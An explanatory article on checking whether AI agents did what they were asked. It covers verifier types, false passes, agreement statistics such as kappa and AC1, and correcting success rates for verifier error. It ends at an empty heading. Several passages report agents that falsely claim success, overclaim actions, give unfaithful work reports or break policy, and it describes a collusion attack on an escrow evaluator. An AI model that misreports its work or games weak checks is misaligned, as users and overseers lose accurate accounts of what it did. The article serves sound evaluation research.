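# Checking Whether an AI Agent Did What It Was Asked: Verifier Disagreement and Added Delay

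## What does it mean to check an agent's result against its instruction?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by using other software as well as writing text. It calls tools, reads the results and chooses its next step. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that agents change data as they go, so one early mistake can spread into everything that follows. When the agent stops, somebody usually needs to know whether the result matches the request. A verifier is a person, a fixed rule or another model, separate from the agent, that examines the run to check this and returns a verdict, often just pass or fail.

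When people ask whether an agent "did the job", they often don't distinguish between the instruction, the intent, the trajectory and the outcome. The instruction is the words a person or program uses to tell the agent what to do. The intent is what the person giving the instruction wanted, including what the words left unsaid. The trajectory is the full record of the run: messages, actions, tool results, and screenshots if the agent works on a screen. The outcome is the answer delivered and the state of the world when the agent stops.

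The trajectory and the outcome can contradict each other. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. Anthropic uses "outcome" for the state of the data alone, but it should also include the agent's answer, because some tasks change no data. For example, a person who asks what a cancellation would cost receives only an answer. In *Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes the training of agents that operate computers, the verifier compares the database before and after the run if the task changes data. If the task only reads data, the verifier compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer.

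*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines the check formally. The agent receives a goal g in ordinary language. Its trajectory is τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, …), where each s is a screenshot and each a is an action such as a click. A verifier is a function V that takes the pair (g, τ) and returns a verdict r, which in the simplest case is 0 or 1. The verifier has to infer the user's intent from the goal, and its only information about the state of the world is what the screenshots show. Much of the disagreement between verifiers comes from these two limitations.

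### An invented example

Suppose a traveller types: "Cancel my Friday hotel booking if cancelling is free." The traveller, the hotel and the booking are invented. The agent can look up bookings, read the hotel's terms and cancel. Looking something up is a read. Cancelling is a write, an action that changes stored data. The run could end in any of these ways:

- The terms allow free cancellation. The agent cancels, the hotel charges nothing, and the agent tells the traveller that the booking is cancelled.
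- The terms set a fee of 80 euros. The agent cancels anyway and tells the traveller that the booking is cancelled, without a word about the fee.
- The terms set the same fee. The agent leaves the booking in place and explains why.
- Cancelling is free. The agent tells the traveller that the booking is cancelled, but the record in the booking system is unchanged.

Three verifiers then check each run. The first is a state check, a fixed rule that compares the final data with an expected result without using a model. The tester who set up the case knows the terms, so they set the expected result to "cancelled" where cancelling is free and "active" where a fee applies. The second is an LLM judge, a large language model that reads the record of a run and returns pass or fail. Here, the judge gets only the conversation. The third is a person who can open the booking system.

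| How the run ends | State check | LLM judge, conversation only | Person with access to the booking system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled free of charge | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Cancelled with an 80-euro fee | Fail: the booking should be active | Pass: the message sounds complete | Fail: the charge is on the account |
| Left in place because a fee applied, and reported so | Pass | Pass, on the agent's word about the fee | Pass: the terms confirm the fee |
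| Reported as cancelled, record unchanged | Fail: the booking should be cancelled | Pass: the message sounds complete | Fail: the booking is still active |

The judge passes all four runs because nothing in the conversations distinguishes the good runs from the bad. A real model might fail one, for instance because a message never mentions whether the cancellation was free, but that would be a guess. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) opens with a real run of this kind. A simulated customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent cancels it even though the airline's policy forbids it. The conversation ends politely. A check of the final database fails the run, but an LLM judge passes it, even though the judge could also read the log of the agent's tool calls.

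The state check makes no errors in the table, but only because the tester wrote a good rule. If the tester had dropped the condition and written "the booking must be cancelled" for every case, the check would pass the 80-euro cancellation and fail the agent that rightly left the booking alone. Even the careful rule checks only the booking record, not the agent's answer. If a fee applied and the agent left the booking in place but falsely claimed to have cancelled it, the record would match the rule and the run would pass. The traveller would then stay at home and perhaps pay for the night.

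A false pass is a failed run that the verifier passes, and a false fail is a successful run that the verifier fails. Both terms depend on reference labels, which are the verdicts that everyone agrees to treat as correct. Here, the person with access to the booking system can supply them. By those labels, two runs succeeded (the free cancellation and the booking left in place) and two failed.

The false-pass rate is the share of failed runs that the verifier passes. The LLM judge passes both failed runs, so its false-pass rate is 2 out of 2, or 100%. The false-fail rate is the share of successful runs that the verifier fails. The judge fails neither successful run, so its false-fail rate is 0 out of 2. For the crude rule "the booking must be cancelled", both rates are 1 out of 2. Published figures do not always use these denominators. Im reports false passes as a share of all runs, which would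 make the judge's figure 2 out of 4, or 50%.

The person's verdicts are less certain than the table suggests. The instruction leaves open whether a cancellation is free if the traveller loses loyalty points or the hotel refunds the money as a voucher, and two careful people could disagree. Rosset and colleagues settle such cases by asking whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume that users care about the main purpose and forgive small departures, such as a table booked through a different website, but not unrequested side effects, such as an added warranty. This is a sensible way to decide, but it is still a convention. Software engineers have long made a similar distinction. In NASA's *SWE-141*, the agency's guidance on independent checks of software, verification means checking whether software conforms to its specified requirements, and validation means checking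 whether it fulfils its intended purpose. A verifier of agents usually has to do both at once, with a one-sentence instruction as the specification.

### Kinds of verifier

Anthropic notes that fixed rules are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can wrongly reject a valid solution that the rule's writer did not foresee. They also need a correct final state to compare the agent's result with. A tester can write this down in advance, but a company serving real customers usually cannot, which is why, as Im points out, deployed services fall back on LLM judges.

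A rule can check less than the full final state. Im's smallest rule compares only whether the task called for a write and whether a write happened. Each of the four hotel endings falls into a different category. The free cancellation is a "correct action", the 80-euro cancellation a "premature commitment", the booking left in place a "correct refusal", and the claim of a cancellation that never happened a "missed action". The rule doesn't check what the write did, so an agent that cancelled Saturday's booking by mistake would also be marked as a "correct action".

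LLM judges can grade free text and open-ended tasks, but their verdicts can vary from call to call, and Anthropic advises developers to calibrate them against human experts. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they also disagree with each other. Some of their agreement is due to chance, and Cohen's kappa is a common statistic that corrects for this.

An agentic verifier is a model-based verifier that can gather its own evidence by opening files, querying systems or using other tools. To check the hotel booking, it would log in and look for the reservation. In a worked example for developers, Anthropic has one agent write a short brief with quotations and another check it. The checking agent fetches every web page the brief cites, searches for each quoted passage and judges whether the passage supports the claim. The writing agent then revises the brief.

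Many model-based verifiers use a rubric, a list of criteria drawn from the instruction and scored one by one. A rubric for the traveller's request might include finding the right booking, reading the terms before acting, cancelling only if cancelling was free, and reporting truthfully. Rosset and colleagues warn about criteria that aren't in the instruction, such as a confirmation email, because they penalise an agent for omitting work nobody requested. They also mark some criteria as conditional. For example, "The booking is cancelled" should count only if the terms turn out to allow free cancellation.

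A verifier can combine these kinds of check. *Fara-1.5* uses rules to compute the differences between the two versions of the database, then an LLM judge decides whether they match the change the task called for and nothing else. In *Gaia2* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents, the verifier compares the agent's writes with a short list of expected ones. It requires exact matches for things like identification numbers and uses a model to assess free text. The agent can make any number of reads without penalty.

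Verifiers also differ in whether they check only the outcome or also the steps that led to it. Suppose the agent cancels without opening the terms, and cancelling happens to be free, so the outcome is right by luck. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares a judge that sees only the goal and the final answer with one that sees every step. The prompt for the second judge counts a right answer reached the wrong way as a failure. Anthropic instead recommends grading what the agent produced, since agents often find good routes that the designers did not anticipate.

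Rosset and colleagues score outcome and process separately. The outcome score is a yes or no on whether the user got what they wanted. The process score is the share of available points the agent earned on the criteria that apply. An agent that does everything right until a login page blocks it can get a full process score and still fail on outcome. Process deserves some weight when an instruction has a condition, such as whether a booking has a fee, because an agent that skips the check will eventually get a case where the condition changes what it should do.

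### Why the agent's own report is not enough

The easiest check would be to ask the agent, but an agent can claim success when it has failed, as in the run that ends with an unchanged record. Researchers have more than one name for this problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls it false success: the agent claims completion, but the state of the system contradicts the claim. In an honest failure, the agent admits that it could not finish, so the customer knows something is wrong. After a false success, the customer thinks the matter is closed, and nobody looks again until the refund fails to arrive.

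Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) define a narrower fault in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. An agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that the evidence in its own context contradicts, such as saying it read a file it never opened. The definition does not require an intent to deceive, and it applies even if the delivered work is correct.

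Sometimes the report is nearly true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that merged changes, ran the tests successfully, uploaded the code and reported "Done". The local work was sound, but the agent had uploaded the code to a new branch in the main repository. The contributor's pull request (a proposal to merge code) tracked a branch in a separate copy, so the changes had not reached it.

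A faulty system can also mislead the agent. In a test from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), a model submits a product return and receives a success message that the testers forged. It then declares the task finished without opening the order to check its status. This is a false success in Advani's sense but not an overclaim in the sense of Smyth and colleagues, because nothing in the agent's own record contradicts the claim. A verifier that reads the whole trajectory would find the same forged message and could easily pass the run. It would have to check the order itself to know whether the return went through.

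### What "independent" can mean

A verifier is by definition separate from the agent, but some verifiers are more separate than others. Engineers of critical software worked on this long before language models. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Checkers with all three take no part in the development, choose for themselves what to examine, and have a budget that the developers do not control. For agents, the equivalent is a verifier that runs in a different process, uses a different model, relies on different evidence and is paid for by someone else.

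A different process means that the check runs separately from the work. On a conference panel reported in *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work* (Oreskovic, 2026), the executive Elena Kvochko compared this to a newsroom, with one agent as the writer and another as the editor, whose only job is to find mistakes. "You don't want AI to grade its own work," Kvochko says. This is a low standard, since a fresh session of the same model already meets it. The National Research Council goes further and requires the checkers to form their own understanding of the problem without influence from the developers. Rosset and colleagues do something similar when they generate the rubric from the task alone, before the verifier sees what the agent did.

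A different model may avoid some of the agent's misreadings, though two models can also share one. In the hotel case, it matters more that the verifier has different evidence. A verifier running the same model as the agent can catch a false claim if it can log in and check the booking, while a different model that reads only the agent's messages can do little about one. For this reason, the National Research Council wants checkers to have their own tools, and wants any tool they share with the developers to be tested further so that it doesn't hide errors. If the agent and the verifier both read the booking through the same faulty interface, they will agree on the wrong status. This is a particular danger with older systems, which weren't designed with agents or verifiers in mind.

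Having a different organization pay the checker removes the pressure to approve. Aaraj (2026), a commentary in *Technology Innovation Institute* by that institute's chief executive, argues that no cloud provider or model developer should be the sole authority on whether an agent stayed within its limits. But the Air Force told the National Research Council's committee that the further checkers were from daily development, the longer their findings took to reach the developers.

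### Where the verdicts go

In testing, developers run an agent on prepared cases before release and after each change. A false pass here makes the agent look better than it is. In training, verdicts determine what a model learns from. *Fara-1.5* uses verifiers to screen out poor runs before training, and *Gaia2* offers its verifier for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that scores well. A false pass does more damage in training than in testing, because the model learns to repeat the failure.

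A check can also be a gate, which must pass before an action takes effect. At that point the verifier has no outcome to inspect, only the proposed cancellation, the terms and the conversation so far. Im describes gates that check the evidence for a write, send an objection back to the agent for correction, or stop the run and hand it to a human. A false fail at a gate leaves the traveller with a booking that could have been cancelled for free, and even a correct verdict adds delay.

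Finally, a verdict can release money. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for hiring agents on the Ethereum blockchain. The client locks the payment in escrow and the provider submits the work. After that, only a designated evaluator can approve the work, which pays the provider, or reject it, which refunds the client. If nobody decides before the deadline, the client can reclaim the money. The evaluator may be the client, a third party or a program. In the public discussion of the standard, one participant described an attack in which the same actor controls both the provider's and the evaluator's addresses. The job completes and the escrow pays out, but the client receives nothing and the audit trail looks normal.

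## How is agreement between verifiers measured?

Raw agreement is the share of runs on which two verifiers return the same verdict. In the hotel example, the LLM judge passed all four runs, while the person with access to the booking system passed two and failed two, so their raw agreement is 50%. This measure is easy to compute but can mislead, because two verifiers will agree on some runs even if neither has looked at them. The judge would have had the same 50% agreement if it had passed all four runs without reading them.

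Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. Suppose verifier A passes a share a of the runs and verifier B passes a share b. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would pass a given run with probability ab, and both would fail it with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The agreement to expect by chance is the sum of the two:

p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Write p_o for the raw agreement that was actually observed. The verifiers beat chance by p_o − p_e. The most they could have beaten it by is 1 − p_e, since agreement cannot go above 100%. κ is the achieved margin as a fraction of the possible one:

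κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

For the hotel judge, a is 1 and b is 0.5, so p_e is 0.5 and κ is 0. This is the right value because a verifier that passes every run gives no information about which runs went wrong.

### The same raw agreement can give very different values of κ

Suppose two verifiers check 100 runs by a middling agent and 100 runs by an agent they usually pass. All the numbers are invented.

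| | Middling agent | Mostly passing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both verifiers pass | 40 | 78 |
| Only verifier A passes | 10 | 10 |
| Only verifier B passes | 10 | 10 |
| Both verifiers fail | 40 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement used by κ | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| κ | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Chance agreement used by AC1 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

For the middling agent, each verifier passes 50 runs. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and κ is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. For the mostly passing agent, each verifier passes 88 runs. Chance agreement is 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.7888, so κ is 0.0112 / 0.2112, or about 0.05. Two verifiers that pass nearly every run will agree on most of them by chance, which leaves little room for agreement above chance.

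Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) report a real case in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether each trial had randomized individuals or whole communities, and chose "individual" for 53, 57 and 51 of them. Observed agreement was 84%, but κ was 0.04.

Zec and colleagues recommend a different statistic, the AC1 of the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as κ but a different estimate of chance. With two possible verdicts, and π as the average share of passes, AC1 uses

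p_e = 2π(1 − π)

and with K categories it uses the sum of π_k(1 − π_k) over the categories, divided by K − 1. This estimate can never exceed 0.5, and it falls as the verdicts become more lopsided, whereas the chance term in κ rises. For the middling agent, both terms are 0.50 and AC1 equals κ. For the mostly passing agent, AC1's chance term is 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.2112, and AC1 is 0.5888 / 0.7888, or about 0.75. The clinical trials had an AC1 of 0.88.

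Two verifiers that each passed 88 of the 100 runs at random would agree on about 79 runs and have an AC1 of about 0.73, so the 0.75 in the table is little better than chance. Verifier A failed 12 runs, and verifier B failed only 2 of those 12. They barely agree on which runs failed, which matters if the point of checking is to find failures. κ is low because of this disagreement, while AC1 stays high, so AC1 does not correct a fault in κ. But κ would also be unstable here, since moving one or two runs between cells would change it a lot. The safest practice is to publish all four counts, because readers can compute either statistic from them but can't recover the counts from either statistic.

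Researchers often translate κ into words using a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the boundaries are arbitrary. The scale does not apply to AC1, which can be high even when the two raters' verdicts are unrelated.

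### Three or more raters

Fleiss' κ extends the idea to more than two raters. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree on a run, averaged over all runs. With three raters, a run's share is 1 if they are unanimous and 1/3 if they split two to one. Chance agreement is the sum of the p_k², where p_k is the share of all verdicts, pooled across raters and runs, that fall in category k. This sum is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from the pool would match. Like Cohen's κ, Fleiss' κ is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by 1 minus chance agreement.

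*TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn recordings of developers' command-line sessions into 1,530 tasks for agents, each with an instruction, a reference solution and automatic tests. A generated task could easily miss what the developer had been trying to do, so three of the researchers audited a random sample of 150. For each task, the auditor first read only the recording with its title and description, and wrote one sentence on what the developer seemed to want. The auditor then read the generated material and marked the task as faithful, drifted or unrelated.

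The three auditors called 139, 135 and 133 of the 150 tasks faithful. Any two of them agreed on 93% to 95% of the tasks, but Fleiss' κ was only 0.67, again because the marks were lopsided. About 90% of them were "faithful", so chance agreement is about 0.83, and each percentage point of raw agreement moves κ by nearly 0.06. AC1 on the same marks would be about 0.94. By majority vote, 136 tasks (90.7%) were faithful and 14 had drifted. A typical fault among those 14 was that the task had lost the recording's main goal and kept only a secondary step.

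Writing down the intent first was a good precaution because it kept the generated instruction from influencing how the auditor interpreted the recording. But all three auditors had helped to build the benchmark, and the protocol did not include asking the developers what they had meant. The κ of 0.67 therefore measures how consistently three colleagues interpret a recording, and they could agree but still be wrong about what the developer meant.

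### Reliability and validity

A verifier is reliable if it gives the same verdict each time it checks the same run, and valid if that verdict is right. An unreliable verifier can't be fully valid, because when it returns both pass and fail on the same run, one of those verdicts must be wrong. But a reliable verifier can still be invalid. If the hotel judge passed the same four runs a thousand times, its self-agreement and its false-pass rate would both be 100%.

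A model can judge consistently on repeated runs and still be swayed by the order in which it sees the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested models that compare two answers and pick the better one. On repeated runs of MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the small model Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, the highest in the published comparison. Yet when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order, it changed its verdict on 19% of items, and on 37% in a harder set, JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable on MT-Bench, at 0.977, but changed only 3.5% of its verdicts with the order. Choosing between the two by repeatability alone would therefore have favored Qwen, despite its greater sensitivity to order.

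*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found the same pattern when it compared scores with human ratings. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its own score exactly 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but its scores correlated less with the human ratings than Qwen's did. On mathematics, LLaMA's correlation with the human ratings was 0.03, close to zero. Both models are small and old, so these results are weak evidence about current judges, but the same test is easy to run on a new one.

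Repeating a check can make its verdict more reliable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95% chance of matching the same judge's verdict over 50 trials. But that 50-trial verdict can itself be wrong, and then more trials make the majority vote more likely to repeat the error.

Agreement between two verifiers is also a form of reliability, and it can mislead in the same way. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a pilot in which raters labelled whether later research had answered a set of astronomy questions. Two leading models from different companies gave identical labels on 67 of 90 items, for a κ of 0.60. Human raters agreed with each other at a κ of only 0.17, and no model agreed reliably with a human. A team that compared only the two models would have found respectable agreement and missed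 that nobody could say which labels were right.

### How a verifier's errors distort a success rate

Errors on single runs add up when somebody reports a success rate. Let s be the agent's true success rate. The verifier passes the successful runs that it does not wrongly fail, plus the failed runs that it wrongly passes:

measured rate = s × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − s) × (false-pass rate)

If an agent actually succeeds half the time, a lenient verifier with a false-pass rate of 0.40 and a false-fail rate of 0.10 will report a success rate of 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 65%. A strict verifier with a false-pass rate of 0.02 and a false-fail rate of 0.30 will report 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 36%. These scores for the same agent differ by 29 percentage points, which is more than the gap between many competing agents.

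The direction of the error depends on the agent's true rate, s, as well as the verifier. The measured rate is too high when s is below false-pass / (false-pass + false-fail), and too low above that point. The lenient verifier overstates the rate of every agent with a true rate under 80%, and the strict one understates it for every agent above about 6%. Errors also shrink the measured differences between agents, because the slope of the formula is 1 − false-pass − false-fail. A real improvement of 10 points measures as 5 points with the lenient verifier and 6.8 with the strict one.

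If both error rates are known, the formula can be turned around:

s = (measured rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

For the lenient verifier this gives (0.65 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 50%, and for the strict one (0.36 − 0.02) / 0.68 = 50%. Epidemiologists have used this method, called the Rogan–Gladen correction, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as standard practice for LLM judges, with the error rates estimated from a human-labelled calibration set.

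### When the correction is unsafe

The denominator is the main danger. Statisticians call it Youden's J, and it is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The hotel judge has a J of 0, so the correction would divide by zero. A small J is nearly as bad, since any error in the numerator grows by a factor of 1/J. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. Writing m for the measured rate over n runs, f for the false-pass rate estimated from n₀ labelled failures, and g for the false-fail rate estimated from n₁ labelled successes, it is

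[ m(1 − m)/n + (1 − s)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + s² g(1 − g)/n₁ ] / (1 − f − g)²

Suppose the lenient verifier checks 1,000 runs, and people have labelled 100 failures and 100 successes for calibration. The corrected estimate is 50%, give or take about 13 points. If the same people had instead labelled 200 randomly chosen runs and ignored the verifier, the margin would have been about 7 points. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when using the verifier gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone. If the verifier's two error rates are equal, the condition implies that both must be below about 15%, even for an agent that succeeds half the time, which is the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

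The correction also requires the verifier's error rates to be the same on the new runs as on the labelled ones, although the agent's success rate can change. This assumption often fails when a team measures the error rates on one agent and reuses them for another. Suppose agent A truly succeeds 50% of the time and agent B 55%. The verifier has a false-pass rate of 0.20 for both, but its false-fail rate is 0.20 for A and 0.35 for B, perhaps because B writes terse final messages. The measured success rates are then 50% for A and about 45% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates leaves A at 50% and lowers B to 41%, so the correction widens A's apparent lead from 5 points to 9 even though B is the better agent.

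This happens with real judges too. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam. Its J was 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. When the models were assumed to share error rates, one comparison on these questions came out confidently negative although the true difference was positive. Fiedler advises estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference. Another method performed better in his simulations. It starts from the agent's human-labelled success rate and uses the verifier's verdicts only to make that estimate more precise, so a mismatch between agents does less harm. But it needs new human labels for every agent, which teams hope to avoid.

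If the measured rate is lower than the false-pass rate, the corrected figure is negative, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out for medical tests, and at least one of the inputs must be wrong. A verifier that reports no failures may also just be missing them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored agents handling customer transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. With a judge like that, a reported failure rate of zero puts no upper limit on the true rate. The paper also warns against mixing units. It measured the judge's misses per failure pattern, but the correction needs them per conversational turn, so it presents its corrected figures as rough illustrations.

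### Finding the error rates

To estimate a false-pass rate, a tester needs runs that are known to have failed. Empty runs are easy to make, but almost any verifier will reject them, so runs that nearly succeed are more informative. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) created such runs in *Back to Basics*. They had built 65 imitation websites for testing web agents, and two graders scored every run: a set of rules that checked the server's request log, and an LLM judge that read a rubric, the log and the screenshots.

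The researchers started from recordings of people doing the tasks. They discarded outdated recordings and those the rules rejected, which left 183. From each they made a complete run that should pass, an empty run that should fail, and a near miss, in which the recording stopped just before the last required step and gave no answer. Both graders rejected every empty run. Each accepted 6 of the 182 near misses, a false-pass rate of about 3%.

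The complete runs are much less informative. The rules passed all of them, but the researchers had used those same rules to select the recordings. The judge passed 97.8%, using a reference answer taken from the same recording. Chu and colleagues build a similar safeguard into *TerminalWorld*, admitting a task only if its tests pass the reference solution and reject both an untouched environment and deliberately incomplete solutions.

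Agents' failures are messier than a truncated human recording, so Pham-Dinh and colleagues also audited runs by ten agents. On the final version of the tasks, the two graders agreed on 93.1% of 3,689 runs, with a κ of 0.85. The audit used 3,759 runs on an earlier version, and a person labeled 120 of them without seeing the graders' verdicts. A random sample of 120 would have contained about nine runs on which the graders disagreed, too few to learn which grader to trust, so the researchers oversampled the disagreements.

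| Verdicts of the two graders | All runs | Runs audited | Rules matched the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 1,235 | 30 | 30 |
| Both fail | 2,256 | 30 | 27 |
| Only the judge passes | 187 | 36 | 2 |
| Only the rules pass | 81 | 24 | 19 |

Agreement rates need to be corrected when hard cases are oversampled. The rules matched the person on 78 of the 120 audited runs, or 65%, but hard cases made up half the sample. Weighting each row by its share of all runs raises the figure to 88.9%. The judge's weighted figure was 92.2%, with a 95% interval from 84.5% to 98.1%. Both graders erred mainly by failing runs that had succeeded. The person agreed with the judge on 34 of the 36 runs that only the judge passed, and with the rules on 19 of the 24 runs that only the rules passed.

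The person passed 3 of the 30 audited runs that both graders had failed. Three is a small number to extrapolate from, but if the proportion holds, both graders wrongly failed about 225 of the same runs, nearly as many as the 268 on which they disagreed. Comparing the graders with each other would not have revealed these shared errors. When weighted to represent all runs, the person's labels imply that the agents succeeded in about 45% of runs, compared with 38% according to the judge and 35% according to the rules. The audit also exposed eight tasks with a faulty check or an unnecessary requirement, which the researchers repaired before their final measurements.

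### Human agreement as a ceiling

All these methods treat human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that either people do not disagree or some fixed procedure settles their disagreements. People do disagree, including on web tasks, so researchers often report how well two humans agree and treat that as the most a verifier could achieve. They reason that a verifier cannot predict the noise in human labels, so it cannot match them perfectly. *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026), a typical case, reports a κ of 0.92 between two people who checked an automatic grader and calls this an upper bound. The grader's agreement with the two people was 0.84 and 0.85, which looks good by comparison.

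A verifier that is right more often than human raters can agree with them more often than they agree with each other, so agreement between two people is not an upper limit on a verifier's agreement with people. Suppose that three raters are each right on 80% of runs and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of runs. A perfect verifier would agree with any one of them on 80% of runs, and with their majority verdict on about 90%. These figures change if the raters tend to make the same mistakes.

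*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) had four people score 168 images, and Fleiss' κ among them was only 0.35. Weighted κ, which gives partial credit for near agreement, averaged 0.53 between pairs of people. The LLM judge's weighted κ was 0.53 to 0.58 against each person and 0.73 against the majority, higher than for any human pair. The 0.73 is partly an effect of averaging, since a majority is less noisy than any of its members. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which scores scientific figures, the model came within one point of the average human score 93.4% of the time, while two humans came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. The paper declines to call its model superhuman because an averaged label and a single rater are different targets. A fair comparison would hold out one person at a time and test both that person and the verifier against the remaining people's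 labels.

Researchers also dispute what human disagreement means. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) argues that people can no longer be treated as an unquestioned gold standard, because models sometimes match or exceed their reliability, but it adds that human disagreement can reflect real ambiguity that a model has missed. For agents, the instruction itself is often ambiguous, as with the voucher refund in the hotel case. A verifier that always gives the same answer there is consistently applying one reading of the instruction, which may not be the correct one.

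Low human agreement therefore limits how well anyone can measure a verifier's quality, but not the quality itself. High agreement can also mislead, because raters with the same poor evidence can all reach the same wrong verdict. Three people who read only the hotel conversations would probably pass all four runs, as the judge did, and their raw agreement would be 100%.

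## Where do people disagree, and can an automatic verifier match them?

Two people can read the full record of a run, agree on what happened, and still reach different verdicts because they disagree about how far an agent may depart from the instruction. A team that wants consistent labels has to settle this in advance for each kind of departure. Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft did this when they built the Universal Verifier, a model-based verifier for web tasks published in April 2026.

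### Cases that split careful raters

Their general test, whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, leaves many hard cases open, so they add more specific rules.

| Case | Universal Verifier's rule | Where a user might object |
|---|---|---|
| The user names one booking site and the agent books the table through another | Outcome passes, since the user mainly wanted a table | The user has points or a voucher on the named site |
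| The agent reports a price of $5.95 as $6 | Outcome passes | The user is comparing two prices a few cents apart |
| The agent leaves an unrequested item in the basket | Outcome fails, and process loses points according to the harm | The item has cost nothing yet and takes one click to remove |
| The agent finds the information but leaves it out of its answer | Outcome fails | The user was watching the screen and saw it |
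| A login wall blocks the task and the agent reports this | Outcome fails, but process can earn full marks | The user supplied no password, so no agent could have succeeded |
| The request omits a necessary detail and the agent guesses | Outcome fails if the result is not what the user wanted | The verifier has no record of what the user wanted |

The rule about booking sites leaves room for disagreement. Rosset and colleagues assume that users are flexible about the site "unless otherwise stated", but in their example the user asks for resy.com and the agent books through opentable.com. Their list of agent errors also includes never trying the named site and silently switching to another. The same run can therefore pass on outcome and still be marked with an error for the switch, and two raters could each cite a rule to support opposite verdicts.

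Although rounding is tolerated, Rosset and colleagues count a wrong figure as a failure. One agent had to look up how well an image-captioning model performed. It reported a 6.2% improvement on a measure of caption quality, but the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%. A person checking quickly would probably miss this error. Rosset and colleagues also fail an agent that didn't look at all the evidence it needed. For example, an agent asked for the highest-ranked hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference fails if it opened the standings of only one of the conference's two divisions.

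Research teams, like individual raters, disagree about how to judge unrequested extras. In one run, the user asked for a comparison of shipping options for a coolant sensor at two online shops, and the agent also put the sensor in the basket. Under the Universal Verifier's rules, the outcome of such a run almost always fails, even if the comparison is good. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) labels side effects separately from success, so an agent that buys the requested product and several others can count as successful. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), which covers agents that operate a computer, the definition of success takes harmful side effects into account. A verifier that agreed perfectly with one of these sets of labels would have to disagree with another.

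Purchases are awkward too, because testers on live websites rarely want an agent to spend real money. Rosset and colleagues call the last step before a binding transaction the critical point. Stopping there counts as a pass if the agent lacks permission to continue, and as a failure if it has permission. One of their tasks is to find the best men's face wash according to two magazines and "then buy it on Amazon", and its rubric requires progress up to the critical point but not beyond. Many users would read "buy it" as permission. In AgentRewardBench, an agent was asked to buy a particular box of cereal on a test copy of a shopping website, where no real money would be spent. It stopped after putting the cereal in the basket, and the run counts as a failure.

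The last two rows of the table give different verdicts to similar outcomes. An agent that stops at a login wall fails on outcome because the user gets nothing from the run. An agent that stops to ask for a missing detail passes, although its user has nothing yet either. The difference is defensible because a question moves the task forward, but a rater who considers only the end state would fail both. If the agent guesses instead of asking, its verdict depends on whether it happens to guess right. If the traveller from the hotel example had two bookings on Friday and the agent cancelled one without asking, only the traveller could say whether it was the right one.

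An agent that hits a login wall must clearly report the obstacle to earn full process marks, and giving up after a single failed attempt counts as insufficient effort. Raters therefore have to judge how many attempts were enough.

### Earlier graders and what they missed

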